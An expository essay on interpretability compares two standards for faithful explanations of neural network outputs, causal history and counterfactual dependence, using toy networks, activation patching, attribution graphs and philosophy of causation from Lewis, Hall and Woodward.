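# Causal history and counterfactual dependence as standards for faithful explanations of neural network outputs

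## What it means for an explanation of an output to be faithful

An explanation of a neural network's output is a claim about why the network gave that output. It may be a list of the input words that influenced the output, a diagram of the internal parts that produced it, or a paragraph the model wrote about itself. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model did or does, regardless of how convincing it sounds. Accuracy here could mean accuracy about the process that produced the output or about how the output would have changed if something had been different.

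An explanation that is right about an output's causal history is usually also right about its counterfactual dependence. If a low income figure led a credit model to reject an application, the figure took part in the computation, and a higher figure would probably have changed the result. The two standards diverge when a network has several parts that can do the same job, when several explanations pass the same tests, and when a model explains itself. Philosophers have found the same divergence in their work on causation and on acting for a reason.

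### From input to output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, the network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its layers then revise these vectors one layer at a time. The values inside the network during a forward pass are called its activations.

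Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, in which each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several parallel heads, each of which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When the model has to continue "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head at the last word can bring in what earlier layers computed at "Colosseum". The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this addition allows researchers to split a final prediction into contributions from individual parts of the network. A network can have a great many such parts. For example, the model in *Language-Switching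 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at every position.

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities. The software picks the next token from that distribution. To generate more text, it appends the token to the input and runs the network again.

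Here, a component is any part of a network that researchers can change separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in activation space (a pattern spread over many neurons). In an intervention, a researcher sets a component's activation to a chosen value during a run, overriding the value the network would have computed, and lets everything downstream respond. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the component had on another input.

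Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with three forward passes. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third pass reruns the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in the Colosseum context. Such experiments are unusually clean compared with studies of people, since nobody can replay a human decision with one neuron silenced and everything else unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that in its example network, a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine every activation and the output.

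### Faithful and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, an extra component trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce text that resembles what a person would say, but nothing in that training ties the text to the computation behind the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give.

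Checking whether people do better with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had no bearing on any prediction. Such highlights are useful, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts usefulness as a third quality beside plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

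The definition then depends on the phrase "true reasoning process", and it is not clear what that refers to. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them, but they do not answer. Instead, they list the assumptions they find behind existing tests, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, reasoning is a matter of inputs and outputs alone, so a program that multiplies by looking up a table and one that multiplies by repeated addition would reason in the same way. Many researchers would reject that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite idea, that many different algorithms can solve the same task, as a common motivation for mechanistic interpretability, the field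 that studies the internal mechanisms of networks.

Later definitions differ on whether faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation or its behaviour. Sun wants explanations to reflect the underlying computation as closely as possible. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input and hold that the general notion of faithfulness is incompletely specified. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat two requirements as one idea, saying that a faithful explanation represents the actual decision-making process and that it correctly predicts how interventions affect behaviour. Yet they class ablating an attention head as a way to get counterfactual explanations, about what would happen without the head,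 and plotting its attention as mainly a way to get factual ones, about what the model attended to.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call their own earlier requirement "vague and incomplete". They examine classifiers built in two stages, where a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because they were provably all that the predictor received. In a hypothetical case, a film review mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed at how short the film was. In the training data, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, but the developers have trained the selector to pick words that a human would cite. So the selector classifies the review as negative because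 of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the verdict to positive.

The explanation "negative, because of 'disappointed'" is correct about the last step but badly misleading about the whole process. It omits both the part of the process that directed the rest and the word whose replacement flips the classification, so it does poorly on either reading of "faithful". To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg propose calling a method faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision process. Their wording suggests the first reading, which concerns what happened on the run, but it does not rule out the second, because causal information can also be information about what would happen under a change.

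### Two standards

Under the history standard, a faithful explanation must cite the process that actually produced the output. It may leave out most of that process, but every factor it names must have contributed to the output on the run in question, by the route the explanation states or implies.

Under the dependence standard, an explanation is faithful if it correctly implies what the output would have been under specified changes. The specification must state which factor changes, to what value, and what stays the same. The route by which the factor affects the output is not part of the test.

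The history standard resembles David Lewis's view in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, and someone who cites only the tyre still says something true about that history. The dependence standard is closer to what a randomised drug trial provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that such a trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. A doctor who tells a patient "you recovered because of the drug" based on such a trial knows that the drug tends to make a difference, but may know nothing about the steps between taking it and recovering.

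Both standards use counterfactuals. Lewis held that a crash depends causally on an earlier skid when, roughly, the crash would not have occurred without the skid. He built causal histories out of chains of such dependence, though he did not want his account of explanation to rest on that analysis. Interpretability researchers also learn what a component does largely by intervening on it and watching the output, as Williams and colleagues describe. Someone who holds the history standard treats an ablation as evidence about a process, which can mislead as other evidence can, whereas for someone who holds the dependence standard and has named that ablation as the relevant change, its result is the fact that the explanation has to get right.

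An explanation may also address either a single output, such as why a model answered "Rome" on this run, or a general behaviour, such as why it gets the locations of landmarks right. The first kind identifies actual causes, the factors that produced that particular output, while the second identifies factors that tend to cause outputs of that kind and can be true without fitting every case. Kadem and Zheng report that attention heads specialised in rare words drew little attention on average and yet were essential for unusual inputs. An account of the model's typical behaviour might reasonably omit those heads, but it would be wrong about a sentence whose outcome depended on a rare word. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this by proposing to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for some tasks and models, or for some regions of the input space, down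 to a single input.

### A network with a backup

A very small network is enough to show that the standards can conflict. It has an input X, an output Y and three internal components, A, D and B. Each of the five is either 0 or 1.

- A = X, so A copies the input.
- D = A, so D passes A's value on.
- B = X and not A, so B is 1 only when the input is 1 and A is 0.
- Y = D or B, so Y is 1 when at least one of the two is 1.

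Let the input X be 1. Then A, D and the output Y are all 1, and B is 0 because A is not 0. If we ablate A by setting it to 0 while keeping X at 1, D falls to 0, but B now meets both of its conditions and switches on, so Y stays at 1.

| Run | X | A | D | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 1, A ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
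| Input 0, A patched from the first run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B is a pure backup. In the intact network A always equals X, so B is 0 on every input, and only an intervention on A can activate it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual query about a network as holding the other external factors as they were. Under this convention, the input stays at 1 when A is ablated because it is external, but B is internal, so it can respond to the ablation. Kadem and Zheng note that downstream components in real networks also compensate for ablated ones.

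"Y is 1 because X is 1" is faithful by both standards, since the input started the process and Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. "Y is 1 because of B" is unfaithful by both, since B was inactive and ablating it would have made no difference. It is harder to say whether "Y is 1 because of A" is faithful when the input is 1 and nobody has intervened. A's value reached Y through D, and no other route carried anything, so someone tracing the computation step by step would include A in the explanation. Someone who ablated A would see no change in the output and might report that A did not matter. But the last row of the table shows that copying A's value of 1 into a run with input 0 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the result also depends on which intervention the experimenter chooses.

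## Explaining an output by the process that produced it

Under the history standard, an explanation describes how something came about, so component A belongs in the explanation of the backup network's output even though Y would have been 1 without it. Lewis described an event's causal history as roughly tree-shaped, except that its branches can split as well as join. Wesley Salmon put more weight on physical connection. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes his 1977 remark that explanations show how events "fit into the causal network of the world". Salmon distinguished this ontic conception from a modal one, on which explaining an event means showing that it had to happen given the other circumstances. On the theory associated with him and Phil Dowe, a causal process carries a conserved quantity, such as energy, and causation occurs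 where such processes meet and exchange some of it.

Some interpretability researchers share this ideal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations that give a continuous chain from cause to effect. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A table of all the model's outputs would be only behaviourally faithful.

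### Production and dependence

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* argues that the word "cause" covers two relations between events. One is dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps to bring about the effect. The two usually go together, but Hall discusses a case in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, there would have been no June fire, because the forest would already have been gone. The June fire therefore depends on the rain, but Hall denies that the rain helped to produce it, since the rain only prevented something that would have prevented the fire.

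The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose one attention head would have lowered the logit for "Rome", but an earlier head switched it off. The answer "Rome" may depend on the earlier head even if that head added nothing to the logit for "Rome".

Hall holds that production is transitive, runs through a continuous series of intermediate events, and is intrinsic, meaning that the causal structure of a process depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Absences cannot produce anything, although other things can depend on them.

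Intrinsicness supports including A in the explanation. Hall suggests finding the same process in simpler surroundings, where nothing interferes, and using it as a blueprint. If we remove B from the backup network, A, D and Y still take the value 1 in turn, but ablating A now turns Y off, so A is a cause. The same chain occurs in the full network, so by intrinsicness A is a cause there too. *Two Concepts of Causation* does not settle how close the match must be, and refers readers to another of Hall's papers for a detailed proposal. A critic could object that removing B changes the rule for Y from "D or B" to "D", so the two chains do not run under the same laws.

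Lewis would also count A as a cause, since his 1973 theory traces causes through chains of dependence. But his histories are wider than Hall's because they include everything that an event in the history depends on, so the April rain is part of the history of the June fire. Under the history standard, an explanation that cites the earlier head is unfaithful if histories contain only producers. If histories are as wide as Lewis thought, the explanation is faithful as long as it says that the head acted by switching off another head that would have lowered the logit.

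### The argument for the standard

The argument has three premises:

1. A why-question about a single output concerns an actual event, such as a model answering "Rome" on this run.
2. To explain an event is to give information about what brought it about.
3. What would have happened on some other run did not bring about anything on this one.

If these are all true, an explanation of a single output has to describe the process on that run correctly, and being right about other runs doesn't make up for being wrong about that one.

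A question about an actual output can also be partly about an output the model did not give, as when someone asks why it answered "Rome" rather than "Paris". Lewis thought that someone who asks such a contrastive question wants to know how the actual history differs from the histories the alternatives would have had. So even on his view, a good answer may require some knowledge of what did not happen.

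Some explanations don't seem to give a cause. Lewis considered a star that stops collapsing because physics permits no denser state, with nothing pushing back against the collapse. He argued that this explanation still gives us information about the causal history, since we learn that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. Similarly, a language model can't produce a token outside its vocabulary because it has no logit for such a token, and no component is needed to block it.

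The premise about other runs is the most doubtful. Because Lewis analysed causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals, even his causal histories imply something about what would have happened otherwise. A history with no such implications would need something like Hall's production, and Hall calls his own analysis of production speculative. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys accounts based on laws, probabilities, counterfactuals, interventions and physical processes, among others, and finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis of causation. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that an explanation must be right about the actual run, but weaker reason to think that counterfactuals are irrelevant to whether it is right.

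### Why a complete history explains little

Researchers can record every activation in a forward pass, whereas most of the history of a car crash is lost. In the 32-layer model mentioned earlier, a ten-token prompt gives about 1.3 million values even if we save only the residual stream after each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know everything about a network at this level and still do not understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the similar example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining anything a biologist would want explained.

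The record also doesn't narrow down the causes. Almost every block adds something to the residual stream, and the logits are computed from the total, so almost every component is part of the history of almost every output. The history of Lewis's crash likewise includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. If naming any part of the history were enough for a good explanation, "because of head 7 in layer 3" would be a good explanation of almost any output.

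Lewis answered that every explanation we can give is partial, and that different parts matter for different inquiries. People who disagree about "the cause" of the crash may agree on its whole history and disagree only about which part is most remarkable or easiest to remedy. Information about a history can also be abstract or negative. If someone asks why a CIA agent was there when a politician dropped dead, "coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot in the recent history. "No component that detects harmful requests was active" could explain a model's answer in the same way, without treating an absence as something that produced the answer.

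Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, turned Lewis's idea into a formula. To find the effect of a set of factors, they take the actual outcome and subtract the average outcome when those factors have the values they take in randomly drawn cases:

effect of Z = actual Y − average Y with Z reset to values from random cases

They then divide the combined effect among the individual factors by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes.

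For example, suppose a forest fire requires both oxygen and lightning, oxygen is always present, and lightning strikes on one day in a hundred. Resetting oxygen to its value on a random day changes nothing, so oxygen scores 0. Resetting lightning in the same way prevents the fire 99 times in 100, so lightning scores 0.99. The formula gives higher scores to abnormal causes, which people also tend to favour. It uses sets of factors because changing one factor alone may have no effect, as when rain and a sprinkler both wet the same grass.

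Lee and colleagues tested the scores on images of coloured digits, using one classifier trained in colour and another trained on greyscale versions. The zeros were white, so changing the hue setting could not affect how either classifier classified them. A method that averages over all images nevertheless attributed the colour classifier's outputs for zeros partly to hue, whereas Lee and colleagues' ranges always included the possibility that hue had no effect. Their method therefore describes individual cases better. But each score compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so someone who holds the dependence standard could use it too. Formalising "causal history" in this way therefore does not show that history matters apart from dependence.

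Harding and colleagues select explanations according to what the listener already knows. In their example, Alice comes back from Rome with a tan, and Bob asks her why. He knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome while it was sunny there, or if she had been to a tanning salon. That leaves five possible combinations of trip, weather and salon. If she answers "because I was in Rome", she rules out all but the two in which being in Rome was a cause. It was sunny in both, so Bob also learns that the weather was sunny, though Alice never mentioned it. If he already knew about the trip, the answer would probably not help him.

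Their account assumes we can already say what counts as an actual cause, so it can help someone choose from a history but cannot determine what the history contains. Lewis thought the same considerations apply to explaining something as to telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. Still, listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. If an explanation names one head out of hundreds, people will assume this head mattered more than the others. The explanation may be true of the history and still leave them with a false belief, unless it also includes how much the head contributed.

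### Reading contributions off a run

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can measure some contributions without intervening. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies each number in the stream's final vector by the matching number in a fixed output vector for that token, then adds the products. Models usually rescale the final vector first, but researchers can treat that run's scaling factor as a constant. The logit is then the sum of what each term in the running sum would give separately.

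A toy model has to continue "The Colosseum is in". Its residual stream has only two numbers, and the output vector is (2, 1) for "Rome" and (2, −1) for "Paris".

| Term in the final sum | Vector | Added to "Rome" | Added to "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Feed-forward block | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
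| Total | (2.5, 1.5) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The final logit for "Rome" is 3 higher than the logit for "Paris". The original token raised both logits equally, so it is part of the history of the "Rome" logit but does not help to explain why "Rome" scored higher than "Paris". Lewis made the same point about his 1979 visit to Melbourne. He could explain why he went there rather than to Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash University, but not by citing his liking for places with good friends and good philosophy, which would have been part of the history of either trip. The feed-forward block is an odder case, because it raised the logit for "Rome" but raised the logit for "Paris" more.

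Hall's tentative analysis of production suggests that not every term in the table produced the answer. He calls a set of events minimally sufficient for an effect if the effect would have followed had only those events occurred at that time, and no smaller part of the set would have been enough. When there is only one such set, its members are the producers. If we treat the three terms as events, all three are needed to make the "Rome" logit exactly 6.5, so all three produced that number. But only the head produced the answer, because it is enough on its own to rank "Rome" above "Paris", while the other two terms are not enough, either separately or together.

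An added term therefore does not always help produce the output that someone wants explained. Two components that add 5 and −5 to a logit cancel out, yet both would look important in a table of such terms. Hall's analysis still uses counterfactuals, since it asks what would have happened if only some of the events had occurred. He accepts that people may therefore want to call it a counterfactual analysis.

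### Attribution graphs

Splitting a logit into terms covers only the last step, so if one head affects the output by changing what a later head does, the effect is counted as the later head's. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace contributions back through the network to the prompt (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Tracing them is difficult because neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, and because the nonlinear steps in a feed-forward block mean that its output isn't a sum of separate effects of its inputs.

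Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks made of features, which are artificial units that are mostly inactive on any given input and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones. The network with these features in place of its feed-forward blocks is called the replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

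That would be too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run, and add error terms for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. All activations and logits then match the original exactly. A feature's input, before its activation threshold applies, is a sum of terms. Each arrow in the graph represents one term, which is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.

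The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to others that promote "DAG". When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. The explanation it gives when asked is different, because it describes carrying.

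These graphs leave out parts of the history. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so tracing stops wherever one appears. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows which information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" has so little influence in the acronym graph. They also prune the graphs, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps a model took.

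The exact match is also limited evidence, because the error terms guarantee it for that prompt even if the features represent the mechanism poorly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that activations match at every layer therefore needs a further check. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the features in the original model to see whether the effects agreed with the graph. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. Across prompts, the results mostly agreed broadly with the graphs, with some deviations. So even a method that calculates contributions from the actual run needs evidence from interventions to support its account of the mechanism.

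### How far back the history goes

The causal history of an output goes back further than the input to the forward pass that produced it. When a model has already written part of an answer, each earlier token came from its own forward pass followed by a random draw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which returns probabilities, from the larger system that samples from them and may also use tools. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 60% and "Italy" 40%, and the software draws "Italy". The forward pass explains why "Italy" had a 40% chance, but not why it was drawn instead of "Rome", since the pass would have been the same either way. The draw can then affect every later token.

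The causal history of an output extends back to the model's training. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, gives the example of facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced the gap considerably.

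Training can also explain why a component exists. Lewis took "we have lungs because they keep us alive" to mean that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs. Similarly, "this head copies names because copying names reduced the training error" explains the head's origin but not what it did on a particular run.

Suppose one engineer writes the backup network by hand and includes B as a precaution, while another trains a network and happens to get the same weights. Given the same input, the two networks have the same activations and respond identically to every intervention. If Hall is right about intrinsicness, the two runs have the same causal structure, so "Y is 1 because of A" is faithful for both or for neither. But "B is there as a precaution" is true only of the handwritten network, and no experiment on the finished networks could show which one was handwritten.

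The same question of scope arises for the dependence standard, because an explanation could specify changes to the training data, among others. Under either standard, it is sensible to state which part of the history the explanation covers. Faithfulness concerns what the model did or does, starting from the input, while training explains how a model that does this came to exist.

### Whether a network's outputs have causes

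Buijsman denies that dependence on inputs or training data is strictly causal. He accepts that a computer goes through a causal process when it runs a network, but argues that people want to understand the function the network approximates, which is a mathematical object, rather than this process. He adds that a network is a kind of software, and that software is an abstract specification distinct from any running copy, since a copy can malfunction while the specification stays correct. On this view, when Erasmus and colleagues (2021) describe a network's operations on a mammogram as causal processes, they are describing an implementation.

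Buijsman still thinks that outputs depend counterfactually on inputs, and he bases explanation on that dependence. So his objection threatens the history standard but mostly not the dependence standard. But he also has to say why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse, because mathematical relations can hold in both directions. He appeals to the order in which any implementation must carry out the steps, and suggests that the asymmetry could come from the direction of causation in those implementations, which brings back some of the physical process he had set aside.

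Explaining a single output, such as why a model answered "Rome" this afternoon, means explaining a particular run on hardware. A function pairs inputs with outputs, but it is not something that happens at a particular time. If a faulty chip had made the model answer "Paris", the explanation would have to mention the fault, which is not part of the function.

A complication for this reply is that hardware works by moving electric charge, while explanations of networks are given in terms of heads and features. A chip may even merge several operations and never store a head's output as a separate value. But Lewis allowed information about a causal history to be very abstract. Someone can correctly describe a process as damped feedback without knowing which part does the damping. Similarly, "the head raised the logit for 'Rome'" can correctly describe what the hardware did.

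Buijsman's objection is stronger when the question is about general behaviour, such as why a model gets landmarks right on any machine that runs it, because the question is not about a single run. Lewis would look for what the histories of those runs have in common, just as he explained why struck matches light by citing the friction, hot spots and release of oxygen that occur each time.

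## Explaining an output by what it depends on

Under the dependence standard, an explanation can leave out the process entirely, as long as it is right about what would have changed the output. The philosophical basis for this standard is interventionism, which holds, roughly, that C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. James Woodward, who developed the view in philosophy, also applied it to explanation. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, quote his requirement that an explanation answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". For example, an explanation that attributes a rejected loan application to a low income should let us work out what the credit model would have decided at other incomes.

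### Setting a variable from outside

A barometer's reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Seeing the needle fall is a good reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) to distinguish setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value. Similarly, a neuron might be active whenever a model answers "Rome" only because an earlier component causes both the neuron's activity and the answer.

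Changing a factor deliberately does not always settle the matter either, since a patient may recover because of a placebo effect when the drug itself does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* therefore gives four conditions that an intervention on X must meet if it is to show whether X affects Y:

- The intervention alone determines X, overriding X's usual causes.
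- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by such a route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those on the route from X to Y.

The causal effect of changing X from x′ to x is then a difference between two interventions, with the background circumstances B the same in both:

effect = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

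When factors interact, the same change to X can have a different effect when the other factors differ. A claim that an attention head raised a logit by 4 therefore needs to specify the prompt.

Overriding one activation during a forward pass seems to meet all four conditions, but Grimsley and colleagues deny this for attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a head takes from each position. They discuss experiments from 2019 in which Jain and Wallace scrambled the weights or searched for very different ones, and Serrano and Smith set many of them to zero, in some cases more than 90%. The predictions often stayed the same. Grimsley and colleagues argue that these interventions were not surgical, because attention is only one part of a larger system and the researchers held only some of its variables constant. They conclude that manipulating the parts of modern language networks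 cannot yield causal explanations.

That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that a surgical intervention must hold constant everything else in the system, including the steps between the factor and the output. No factor that acts through intermediate steps could pass such a test, and Woodward's fourth condition exempts those steps. A better reason for caution is that an attention head's weights at one position add up to 1. A researcher who lowers one weight and keeps the total at 1 must raise others, so the result is about the whole pattern of weights.

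Some things count as causes under interventionism but not under a theory of production. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, the failure to water counts as a cause because watering would have saved the plant. The attention head that switched off another head in the earlier example also counts as a cause. Under the dependence standard, an explanation that cites this head can be faithful without mentioning the head it switched off.

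Interventionism requires a more precise description of a change than Lewis's theory of counterfactuals does. Suppose a network outputs 3 only when its input is exactly 1.5, which is its actual input. On Lewis's theory, "if the input were between 1 and 3, the output would be 3" is true because the actual input is already in that range and the output is 3. On an interventionist reading it is false, since an input of 2 would give a different output. For the same reason, "the bank would have lent to you if you had earned more" is false if an extra £1 would not have been enough, so the statement has to specify an amount.

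### Selection, testing and control

One argument for the standard is that it selects the factors that matter. In the earlier toy model, removing the original token would still leave "Rome" ahead of "Paris" by 3, so the token is left out of the explanation of why "Rome" won. But dependence alone does not exclude everything irrelevant. The car crash would not have happened if the driver's grandmother had never been born, so we can leave her out of the explanation only by limiting the changes we consider, for example to what the driver could have done that evening.

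We can also select the factors in an explanation without using counterfactuals. In the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we start with all the physical influences on an event and remove every detail that isn't needed to derive the event. If we only want to know why a window broke, we can leave out the exact shape of the cracks and whatever determined it. We can try something similar with the backup network. "A is 1", "D copies A" and "Y is 1 whenever D is 1" together imply that Y is 1, and the derivation fails if we remove any one of them. A therefore stays in the explanation even though ablating it doesn't change the output. So someone who holds the history standard can also leave out irrelevant detail.

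The argument from testing is stronger, because a claim about dependence predicts the result of an experiment that researchers can often run. Recording activations can't replace that experiment, since different causal structures can produce the same record. Suppose head H always copies the input X, and the output score is always 3X. The network might compute the score as X + 2H, or as 3X without using H. If we set H to 0 while X is 1, the score falls to 1 in the first case and stays at 3 in the second. In a network this small we could read the weights instead, but that is much harder in a large one.

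Knowing what an output depends on also helps people predict and control it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that merely correlates with toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. In the first case, the model is more likely to behave safely on new requests. A developer who wants to prevent unfair refusals needs to know which of the two the refusal depends on, but may not need to know every step between it and the output. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have suppressed toxic outputs by intervening on selected attention heads.

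### Damaging a good run and restoring a bad one

To test a component by ablation, a researcher compares a measurement, such as the difference between two logits, with and without the ablation. Kadem and Zheng describe how Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT. Most heads made little difference to performance.

Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest and a corrupted one on which it does not. It can go in either direction:

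- To damage a good run, the researcher runs the clean prompt with one activation copied from the corrupted run, and checks whether the behaviour disappears.
- To restore a bad run, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt with one activation copied from the clean run, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

Researchers often call these noising and denoising. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) supports both for studying reward models, which score other models' responses. It uses the response that people preferred as the clean input and the one they rejected as the corrupted input. A normalised score of 1 means that patching a component removes the reward model's whole preference for the better response.

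The two directions test different things, as two logic gates with inputs P and Q show. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. For each gate, both inputs are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run.

| Run | P | Q | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with P from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
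| Corrupted, with P from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting P to 0 in the clean run turns the AND gate off, so P is necessary for that gate's output in that context. The OR gate stays on because Q is still 1. Setting P to 1 in the corrupted run turns the OR gate on, so P is sufficient there, but the AND gate stays off because Q is still 0. The results for Q are the same. A researcher who only damages components in clean runs, one at a time, will miss both inputs to the OR gate, and one who only restores components in corrupted runs, one at a time, will miss both inputs to the AND gate.

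The earlier backup network behaves like the OR gate in this respect, since ablating A did nothing while patching A into the run with input 0 raised Y to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally, for an idealised model, that there can be groups of two or more components in which patching any single one is enough to flip a decision, although ablating any single one is not. The sizes of the two effects depend on different quantities, and without further assumptions neither limits the other.

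### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of an input into the part that passes through a chosen component, called the mediator, and the part that reaches the output by other routes. Mueller and colleagues trace these measures to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. The method became more widely known in interpretability in 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to score neurons and attention heads.

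Let M(x) be the value the mediator takes by itself when the input is x, and let Y(x, m) be the output when the input is x and the mediator is set to m. If the input changes from x₀ to x₁, the effects are:

- total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The direct effect is how much the output changes when we change the input but keep the mediator at its old value. The indirect effect is how much the output changes when we keep the old input but give the mediator the value it would have had with the new input.

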